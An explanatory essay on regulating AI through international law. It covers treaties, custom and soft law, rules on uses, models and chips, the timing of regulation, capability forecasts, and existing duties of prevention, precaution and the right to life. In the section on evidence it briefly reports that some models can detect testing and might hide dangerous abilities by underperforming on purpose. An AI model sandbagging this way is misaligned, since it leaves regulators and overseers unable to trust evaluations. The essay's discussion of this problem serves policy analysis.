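# Regulating future AI capabilities and present AI uses in international law

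## What an international rule on AI can regulate

International law on artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules states accept among themselves for how they, and the companies and people under their authority, build and use AI systems. So far states have agreed mostly on non-binding texts. If they want binding rules, they have to choose what to regulate. A rule can cover existing uses of AI, such as scoring citizens or selecting military targets. It can also cover the large general models behind many of those uses, or abilities that no AI system has yet.

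An international rule on AI can regulate a use of AI, an AI model, or the materials from which developers make models. Whether the regulated thing exists yet is a separate question, though people often combine the two into a single scale from "present" to "future". A rule can cover models already on sale or a use that nobody has tried.

### How states make law for one another

There is no world legislature, and Crawford's *Sources of International Law* describes law-making between states as decentralised. In Crawford's account, a proposed rule counts as law if one of a few recognised sources attests it. The International Court of Justice (2019), the main court of the United Nations, takes its primary sources from Article 38 of its statute, which lists treaties, custom and general principles of law. Treaties and custom matter most for AI, along with soft law, which consists of non-binding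 declarations, principles and standards.

A treaty is a written agreement by which states or international organisations intend to bind themselves. Its title hardly matters, since the same basic rules govern conventions, charters, protocols and agreements, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. A "declaration" is less likely to be binding, because states often choose that word to announce aspirations without taking on obligations.

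States usually join a treaty in two steps, signing and then ratifying. A state that has signed must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it consents to be bound by the terms only when it ratifies. The time between the two lets the government win approval at home and pass any necessary legislation. A state may also enter a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids it or it would undercut the treaty's purpose. Multilateral treaties commonly need a fixed number of ratifications before they take effect, which can take a long time. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, but two years later it had only one of the five ratifications it needs, from the European Union, according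 to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Custom is law that comes from what states do. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set two conditions: a general practice among states, and acceptance of that practice as law. Acceptance as law means that states follow the practice from a sense of legal right or obligation rather than out of habit. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for a minimum time.

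The lack of a minimum period may help with a fast-moving technology, but the other conditions are less helpful. Company conduct does not count as practice, so if every leading developer tested its models in the same way for ten years, that alone would not create a customary duty to test. A UN resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself either, though it can serve as evidence of one. Customary rules are even harder to establish for technology that does not exist. States can make statements about it, and these count as practice, but there is little other conduct to consider.

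Consent limits both treaties and customary law. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a state that clearly and persistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting. The International Law Commission left open whether this exemption applies to peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart. Only a few countries host the leading AI developers, so a treaty on those developers' models would leave most of the models uncovered if these countries stayed out. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, sees a case for starting with a small group of states, which could agree sooner. Such a treaty would have less legitimacy, because the harms are unlikely to stay within the group's borders, so Baker proposes that the founders open it to all states and commit to working towards a global treaty.

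Soft law avoids these hurdles. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Chesterman (2026) notes that most global norms on AI are non-binding. He does not treat this as simply a failure, because human rights norms also began with commitments that many states joined but that required little of them. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI governance, since participation has not been wide. By a 2024 UN estimate, the G7 states had joined all of the most prominent AI initiatives, while about a hundred other states had joined none.

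### How the rules reach companies

Private firms build the most capable models. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) cites a Stanford index showing that, by 2022, industry had released all but three of dozens of significant machine learning models. Treaties, however, are agreements between states. Baker describes how each party usually promises to impose the agreed duties through its own domestic law. If a treaty required safety tests before release, it would affect a developer only after the developer's home state had ratified the treaty, passed a law and empowered a regulator to enforce it. A treaty could place duties on corporations directly, but this is less common, and Baker expects that states would still have to enforce them.

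The wording of recent UN texts reflects this distance. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights, as Chesterman points out. In its first resolution on AI, from March 2024, which is non-binding throughout, the General Assembly only "encourages" the private sector to obey applicable law.

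Chesterman concludes that power over AI has shifted from public to private hands. That seems right about day-to-day decisions, since companies choose what to build, how fast, and when to release it. But states can still intervene. US export controls on advanced chips have already constrained who can train the most capable systems. States can also reverse their own domestic policies, however. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the numerical values that training produces, without which a model cannot run), and the next administration declined to enforce them. A treaty obligation would have been somewhat harder to drop.

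### Uses, models and inputs

Baker identifies three points at which binding international controls could take hold, and each catches a different kind of danger.

A rule on uses governs what people do with an AI system. The model for such rules is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses into tiers by risk and bans the worst, including social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour or traits and treating them accordingly. This approach is attractively simple, because states can name and prohibit a harmful use, and add others later if they manage to agree. But a list of banned uses deals mainly with deliberate misuse. If an electricity company lawfully runs its grid with an AI system and the system malfunctions, no one has broken a rule on uses. Baker raises the same problem for the more extreme case in which developers lose control of an advanced system.

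A rule on models applies to building, testing or releasing an AI model, whatever the model is later used for. States might require developers to guard model weights against theft, or to test models against agreed safety measures and hold back any that fail. They might also require one another to warn when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or to give notice before a large training run begins. The strictest version would require other states' approval for training. These rules cover accidents as well as misuse. They also burden harmless work unless negotiators agree on a threshold of size or ability below which the duties do not apply, and someone has to keep updating that threshold as the technology improves. Baker adds that states will want the benefits of advanced AI, so the rules must leave a safe way to develop systems above the threshold.

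A rule can also regulate the inputs to training a model, such as data, algorithms and computing power. Baker thinks computing power is the easiest of these for states to control, because it depends on physical chips that officials can count, track and withhold, and because very few firms make the advanced ones. States could deny chips to countries that break a wider agreement, or steer them towards certain developers. Precedents include the export controls that Western states coordinated during the Cold War and the Wassenaar Arrangement that followed. Controlling chips is a blunt method, because the same chips can serve a hospital's model or a weapons laboratory's. Finished models and chip-making know-how can also spread without any chip crossing a border, so Baker would restrict those too.

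Maas cuts the subject differently. As Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, summarises it, Maas pictures AI as a stack of four layers:

- techniques, the algorithms and methods of computation
- capabilities, the functions that those techniques make possible
- applications, the use of a capability in a particular field
- impacts, the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power

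Applications correspond to Baker's uses, and capabilities are what a rule on models usually tries to track. The stack does not include chips. Techniques are another possible target, though Baker does not single them out. Chesterman reports that Maas is sceptical of banning techniques, because a technique either has both peaceful and military applications or does not match any identifiable harm. Maas would focus on capabilities, whereas Rayón-Viña holds that regulation should address the change AI brings about in society. These views are compatible if a rule is justified by AI's impacts and directed at its capabilities.

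### Whether the thing exists yet

Each kind of rule can concern something present or something still to come.

| The rule attaches to | Exists today | Does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| A use | A ban on social scoring | A ban on AI control of nuclear launch |
| A model | Safety tests for today's frontier models | A ban on building superintelligence |
| An input | Export controls on advanced chips | Duties on chips that can report how their owners use them |

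Several proposals would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before it is developed. Monitoring individual chips is a nearer prospect. In 2024, Baker expected that future advances might make it possible.

Some things that a rule on AI might prohibit do not exist yet because nobody has done them, and others because nobody can. Only the second kind is hard to define. No state has announced that it has handed a nuclear launch decision to AI, so a ban would come before the use. But engineers could connect an existing model to a launch system, and everyone understands what that would mean, so drafters could write the prohibition in ordinary words today. Chesterman reports that a red line (a use that states agree must never occur) on AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining traction. Superintelligence is harder to regulate because nobody can build it yet.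 Drafters would have to define something they cannot examine, choose a test for recognising it, and decide how far short of it developers must stop.

The middle row of the left-hand column is complicated. General-purpose AI, the kind of model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, is already in wide use. "Frontier" AI is the most capable part of it at a given moment. A frontier model is a product with an owner and a release date, though people sometimes dismiss rules on frontier models as rules about science fiction because the word "frontier" suggests something still to come. How much such a model can do remains uncertain. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes today's advanced models as general-purpose tools whose applications are still emerging, and says their scale makes their full abilities hard to grasp. The US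 government has treated these models as a present concern. By Chesterman's account, worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration in 2026 to provide for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release, using classified benchmarks.

A duty to test AI models addresses both present systems and future capabilities. It requires developers to test models that already exist, and it may be how governments first learn of an ability that did not exist the year before.

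### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers on AI and society have long sorted their concerns into "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed published definitions and found that writers used these terms to mean several things at once, sometimes within one definition. Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly when AI is much more advanced.

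Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** is the concern about current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come at once or much later?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the issue, and how much is speculation?
- **Extremity:** does the concern cover harms of every size, or chiefly the very large ones?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree. They are related, since anyone who looks for the largest harms will probably have to accept more speculation, but they vary independently often enough to matter. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting the late impacts of current capabilities. Unfair decisions by today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, and applications that need large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. A ban on social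 scoring could rest on this reasoning, although most people would call it "near-term".

The nuclear case shows the opposite confusion, in which a present risk is mistaken for a distant one. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) calls the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk in the military field. Few would dispute its severity, but the risk does not depend on more capable AI. A mediocre system in the wrong place would be enough, and an error could have its effect within an hour. A government that took "long-term" to mean that the matter could wait would be mistaken.

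Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about research priorities, so their scheme needs some adjustment for law. Researchers can place themselves anywhere on a spectrum, but treaty drafters must specify which systems the treaty covers. They therefore have to pick a point on the capabilities scale, even if there is no natural cutoff. Certainty and extremity affect whether states will agree to regulate a system and how heavy a burden they will accept, but they do not help define what is regulated.

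### Conventional, military and advanced AI

Maas also divides the field by subject matter. In Chesterman's summary, "conventional" AI covers the widespread civilian applications that most current debate is about, "military" AI covers international security, and "advanced" AI covers the wider potential for misuse, mistakes and systemic risk that AI safety bodies track. This division helps explain why different diplomats and experts have worked separately on what may be the same model. It does not settle what a rule should regulate, since a rule on military AI could restrict either a use or the export of a chip.

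The military discussion began first, around 2009, and was taken up under a UN weapons convention in 2014. Civilian AI entered mainstream debate around 2016, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted non-binding recommendations on AI ethics in 2021. Serious work on advanced models began only around 2022, when ChatGPT arrived. Each community formed around the systems it had in view at the time, which for the military community were weapons.

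General-purpose models fit this arrangement badly. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly over military use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the department not to use it for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Chesterman sees the dispute as a sign that the boundaries between the communities may blur further. The military talks cover lethal decisions, human rights bodies cover surveillance of a population, and the safety institutes test models of this kind. The dispute also reversed the usual direction of control, since a company was trying to restrain a state. A treaty rule on either use would bind the state directly, as the user, regardless of what a supplier managed to negotiate.

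## Why it is hard to know when to act

States that agree on what a rule should cover still have to decide when to adopt it. They may regulate the wrong thing if they act early, because nobody knows yet how the technology will develop. But if they wait, hospitals, companies and armies may come to depend on it, making it slow and expensive to change.

People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in England, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

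Some rules on AI largely avoid the dilemma. States would give up little by banning AI control of nuclear launch, for example, if they adopted the ban before any of them relied on such a system. General-purpose AI is a harder case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert body that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users. Yet the panel cannot say with confidence what AI will do to employment. In Collingridge's account, ignorance comes before dependence, but with general-purpose AI the two seem to overlap.

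Law also changes more slowly than technology, a related difficulty known as the "pacing problem". Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Faster legislation would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators might still not know which law to pass.

MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that slow institutions matter more as technology speeds up because people cannot think, talk or learn much faster than they do now, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. If everything accelerated together, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill's example is the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give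 at least 15 days' public notice. Treaties also have fixed steps, many of which depend on national parliaments with other business.

### The evidence dilemma

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN panel applied this kind of reasoning to AI and described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can make major decisions now, on weak scientific evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it has come too late. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment that predates the panel, had already used the term and warned that measures adopted before the evidence is clear may turn out to be ineffective.

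The panel's mandate is scientific, so it does not tell governments which risk to take. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did so at the launch, telling them "do not wait" because the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have in the outcome (UN News, 2026). His argument reflects one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control as it develops. It gives governments a good reason to act soon, but it does not help them choose a rule.

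The panel found rapid progress on most of the tests it examined. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and about 95% by 2026. The top score on FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An index that combines roughly 40 such tests has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

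These tests are becoming less useful, however. When models score almost perfectly, a test can no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. The panel lists other problems that would remain even with harder questions:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly receive the data that developers choose to share.
- Models may have memorised published answers during training.
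- Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model that can also deceive could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose.
- AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are hard to test, and groups of agents may behave in ways that tests on a single agent miss.

If a model can hide what it is able to do, another year of testing may reveal little more about its abilities. That would weaken the case for waiting, which assumes that time brings clearer evidence. The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends tests that change constantly, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. Monitoring probably helps least in deciding when to act, because it starts only once the model is in use.

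The panel could not reach a confident conclusion on several questions. It does not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains across an economy. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel cannot say how large that risk is. It also found over 40 types of governance instrument in use, but few are checked for real-world effect, so governments lack evidence about the remedies as well as the dangers.

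Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's preliminary report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. This matters little for test scores, which outsiders can look up, but more when the panel has to judge disputed risks.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the public cannot see it. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says their November 2026 report found that test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Mother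 Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Treaty negotiators relying on the published version would have to trust METR's reading of data they could not check.

### A simple decision model

A small calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. Suppose states suspect that a coming AI capability is dangerous. They can adopt a rule now, or wait until they know and adopt one then if they need it. Let:

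- **p** be the chance that the capability is dangerous
- **L** be the loss if it is dangerous and there is no rule
- **K** be the cost of an early rule that turns out to be needless
- **r** be the share of the loss that a late rule can no longer avoid
- **e** be the share of the loss that an early rule avoids

If states act early, they pay K when the capability proves harmless. When it proves dangerous, they suffer whatever part of the loss the rule failed to avoid. The expected cost is (1 − p)K + p(1 − e)L. If they wait, they lose nothing in the harmless case and rL in the dangerous one, for an expected cost of prL. Acting early is therefore better when:

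(1 − p)K < pL(r + e − 1)

The last bracket equals e − (1 − r), the share of the loss an early rule avoids minus the share a late rule would still avoid. It measures what states gain by acting early.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 1000, and that an early rule would avoid 70% of the loss and a late rule 40%. Acting early rather than late then reduces the expected loss by 30 (0.1 × 1000 × 0.3). Since there is a 90% chance that the early rule is needless, states should act early if a needless rule would cost less than about 33 (30 / 0.9), or roughly 3% of the loss they fear.

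If the drafters understand the capability less well, their early rule might avoid only 40% of the loss, the same share as a late rule. The right-hand side then falls to zero, and acting early is not worth any cost. This is true however large p or L is, because the early rule works no better than the late one. Precaution, the principle that scientific uncertainty is not by itself a reason to put off measures against serious harm, answers the objection that p is too uncertain to act on, but it does not help if e is low.

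The model's most important omission is the chance to correct an early rule. Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions flexible and limit the harm from mistakes, so that people could learn as they went. Suppose a permanent rule would cost 60 if it proved needless. With the first set of numbers, states should wait. If they could instead review the rule and repeal it in time to halve that cost, K would be 30 and they should act. Correction also helps when the danger is real, because states can replace a weak early rule with a better one, which raises e. The value of correction depends on how easily the parties can amend the treaty.

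The model also depends on the assumptions that waiting will reveal whether a rule is needed and that states will then adopt one. Hidden abilities and redacted reports make the first assumption doubtful, and a state that profits from the capability may block the rule. Both problems make waiting worse than the formula implies. But the model also leaves out the burden of running a rule that was needed. An early rule runs for longer, so including this burden would weaken the case for acting early.

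Finally, the model describes a single decision-maker, but the many parties to a treaty might choose different values of K. A state that hosts leading developers might put K at 50, while one that hosts none might put it at 5. With a limit of 33, they would disagree about whether to act even if they agreed on every other number.

### Treaty time and AI time

The value of r depends partly on what happens while states negotiate. When states discussed international control of nuclear energy after 1945, for example, the United States already had the bomb. AI capabilities may also grow a great deal between a treaty's first draft and its entry into force.

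METR measures this growth with "time horizons". Skilled people and AI models attempt the same large set of tasks, mostly in software, and each task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

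At that rate, the horizon doubles about 6.7 times in two years, growing roughly a hundredfold from 27 hours to 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Ratifications of the Council of Europe's AI convention have already been pending for two years, not counting the time it took to negotiate.

This calculation assumes that the rate will hold for two years, and nobody knows whether it will. Over the twelve years since UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, the same calculation would give a trillionfold increase, which shows how quickly such extrapolations become absurd. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. The panel cited a range of four to seven months in July 2026, so the table shows both ends of that range and METR's newer figure. Ten months is the time between the panel's preliminary report and the May 2027 UN meeting that its next annual report will inform,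 according to the panel's page on its *Preliminary Report*.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 7-fold | about 100-fold |
| 4 months | about 6-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | about 3-fold | about 11-fold |

Even in the slowest case, horizons would nearly triple from one report to the next. The panel plans to publish short briefs on fast-moving issues between reports, which should help.

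METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing looks more reliable than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

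For a treaty, the length of a model's time horizon may matter as much as how fast horizons are growing. If a treaty imposed extra duties once a model reached a horizon of 100 hours, an error by a factor of 2.3 would be about 1.2 doublings, so at METR's rate regulators might apply the duties about four months too early or too late. That is tolerable compared with the years that ratification can take. A more serious problem is that a time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, not how dangerous the model is, and even a short task can do great harm.

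### Progress is uneven

METR's tasks favour work that a computer can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method suits programming and mathematics, where success is easy to verify. Models did much worse when METR added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

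*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar pattern. The three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another measure showed none, though there was too little earlier data to be sure.

OpenAI's internal figures are lower than METR's. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. If an agent fails slightly more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, its horizon on that work is at most a few hours. METR found a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ. Naam's *The Most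 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. That may be right about level and pace, but a doubling of the success rate in seven months is still fast compared with any treaty process.

Uneven progress can also mean that a dangerous ability arrives early. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A government that had used that trend to time a rule would have been about seven months late.

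Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. The UN panel reports striking discoveries by advanced models, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But the companies testing Mythos Preview were also spending far more than usual on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. On curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Even with all the public evidence, a regulator asking whether "hacking ability" had jumped could have confirmed it for only one half of the skill and would have remained unsure about finding flaws.

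### How far forecasts diverge

Forecasts of full automation matter to the timing of a treaty because they affect both p and the time available to negotiate. Some forecasters expect AI that can do all AI research by itself within about a year. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told readers in late 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had tried to slow down and nothing close to full automation existed by the end of 2028. Even most people who fear extreme risks think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones.

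Economic forecasts are even further apart, and the panel found that they span an order of magnitude. The most cautious estimate has AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. A large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters gave a median of about 1.2% a year for US productivity growth by 2030, rising to only 1.9 or 2% if AI advances rapidly. Both figures are lower than would be expected if AI had replaced most workers. The gap comes mainly from disagreement about how labour markets would absorb AI, not about the technology itself, since most of the variation arose among people considering the same scenario for AI progress.

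That distinction can help negotiators decide which rules to take up first. A treaty on AI's effects on work would depend on the disputed part of these forecasts, but a duty to test models for hacking ability would depend on it much less, since that ability can be dangerous whether or not companies replace their staff with AI.

The dates also limit what kind of agreement is realistic. If Kokotajlo is right, a treaty that takes two years to ratify would arrive too late, and governments would have to rely on domestic law and quick informal agreements. If full automation is ten years away, they have time to negotiate a binding agreement. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or later. For states, that would mean starting work on a treaty now while taking faster measures that do not depend on it.

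## What existing international law already requires

International law already obliges states to control some of the dangers of AI, although none of the relevant rules mentions it. Some of these rules came from disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines and river pollution, and others from human rights treaties and the law of war. The customary rules bind even states that would never join a treaty on AI. How far a duty applies to AI systems that have not been built yet depends mainly on its trigger, the condition that must be met before the duty applies. The duties also differ in how much care they require and in what a state owes after a breach.

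### The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only when the consequences were serious and the injury was shown by clear and convincing evidence.

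In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The Court did not limit this rule to pollution or any other kind of activity, so it is probably the best basis for applying the duty to software.

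In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the two countries share. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary, is the fullest statement of the duty to prevent such harm. An official record of the project, the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no UN treaty based on the articles, so they serve as guidance on the law rather than as a binding text.

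The articles apply where there is a risk of significant harm in another state. The Commission measured risk by combining the probability of harm with its magnitude, so a small chance of disaster counts, as does a high chance of lesser harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, used the same formula for environmental harm in areas outside any state's jurisdiction. Many of the severe dangers that people fear from frontier AI would be improbable but disastrous, if they are foreseeable at all.

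The Commission judged foreseeability by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known when the activity took place. If no such observer could have seen the danger, the activity carried no risk in the legal sense, even if it later did great harm. A company's ignorance is no excuse if such an observer would have seen the danger. Foreseeable risk can also change over time. An earthquake can make a safe reservoir dangerous, and new scientific knowledge can reveal a weakness that was always there. An AI model might likewise come under the duty months after its release, when researchers find out what it can do.

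The Commission wrote that the duty extends beyond activities already known to be risky, and that states have a continuing obligation to identify other risky activities. This obligation may be the most important part of existing law for future AI. A government does not have to prevent harm from a capability that nobody could anticipate, but it cannot defend itself by saying it never tried to learn what the models on its territory could do.

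The standard of care is due diligence, which requires reasonable effort but not success. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists factors that make the standard stricter or looser, including a state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source and the severity of the possible harm. The International Law Commission expected more of wealthy states with developed institutions. It also said states should assess hazardous activities and require authorisation before they begin or undergo major changes, such as the large-scale use of a new technology. For AI, that could mean requiring a licence before a dangerous training run or release, which would go well beyond the voluntary scrutiny that the United States arranged in 2026.

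In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The opinion is not binding, but *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes it as authoritative guidance. Much of it would help a state worried about AI. The Court held that states must consider the long-term risks of current activities and actively seek the scientific information they need to judge them. It also held that non-binding standards can help define the care required, so widely accepted guidelines on testing models might acquire some legal weight without a treaty. But the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the risk is beyond dispute. The UN's scientific panel on AI could not say how large some of the gravest AI risks are, so a court would probably allow governments more latitude.

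Whether the duty covers software is debatable. The Commission's articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", which must follow from the activity itself and not from a later policy decision. The Commission gave the example of stockpiled weapons, which could explode by accident but would be fired only if someone decided to fire them. A model that malfunctions and shuts down a power grid resembles the accident, while a government's decision to attack with the model resembles the firing. But even the malfunction causes harm through code rather than through air or water, so it may not count as a physical consequence.

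States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. At least 13, including France, Germany and Japan, regard it as binding. Others see too little state practice to support a customary duty, and UN texts treat it as a voluntary norm. The United States is among the doubters, which matters because it hosts several leading AI developers.

A state that breaches the duty must stop, and may have to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. It must also make full reparation for any damage, by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong. The Court confirmed in 2025 that responsibility does not depend on damage, so a state can be in breach before any damage occurs. But the remedy can be slight. In *Pulp Mills* the Court found that Uruguay had breached only its procedural duties, and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient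 remedy.

### Precaution when the science is uncertain

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which states adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992, lack of full scientific certainty about threats of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". A credible threat is enough to trigger the principle, which then calls for measures that are cost-effective and within the state's capabilities. The principle is therefore a response to the argument, which a government might make, that the dangers of future AI are too uncertain to trigger any duty.

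Lawyers have long disputed whether precaution is customary law. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as custom, but in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards that recognition. In 2025 the International Court of Justice held that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out what due diligence requires, and that a state fails to meet that standard if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. The court did not settle whether precaution is itself custom. On its view, precaution lowers the amount of evidence needed to trigger the duty of prevention and has no separate remedy.

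Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law, which states have already extended from the environment to public health and hazardous technologies. In their view, the alarm among AI experts meets the principle's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that states are legally obliged to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction.

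The weakest step in the argument is extending precaution beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite Arie Trouwborst, who finds that precaution in general international law applies only to the environment, and the wording of Principle 15 supports that reading. They also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them, because developers hold most of the relevant information. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the Court declined to read precaution that way in *Pulp Mills*.

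The precautionary principle would be more useful to a state defending its own rules than to one trying to make other states adopt them. If a state banned a foreign AI product and its trading partners complained, the state could argue that it had relied in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that kind of reliance for health measures in a 2001 case on asbestos.

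Critics such as John McGinnis object that the benefits of AI are certain and its existential risks are speculative, and that regulators should therefore wait until they know more. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration allows for this objection because it refers to cost-effective measures, and nobody can judge whether a measure is cost-effective without comparing costs. However, waiting may not bring better evidence.

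### The right to life

Human rights treaties require states to protect people directly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees the right to life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. This means taking reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state.

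European cases show what can make a threat foreseeable. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living nearby. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the same court drew on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess an industrial risk seriously and to inform the public.

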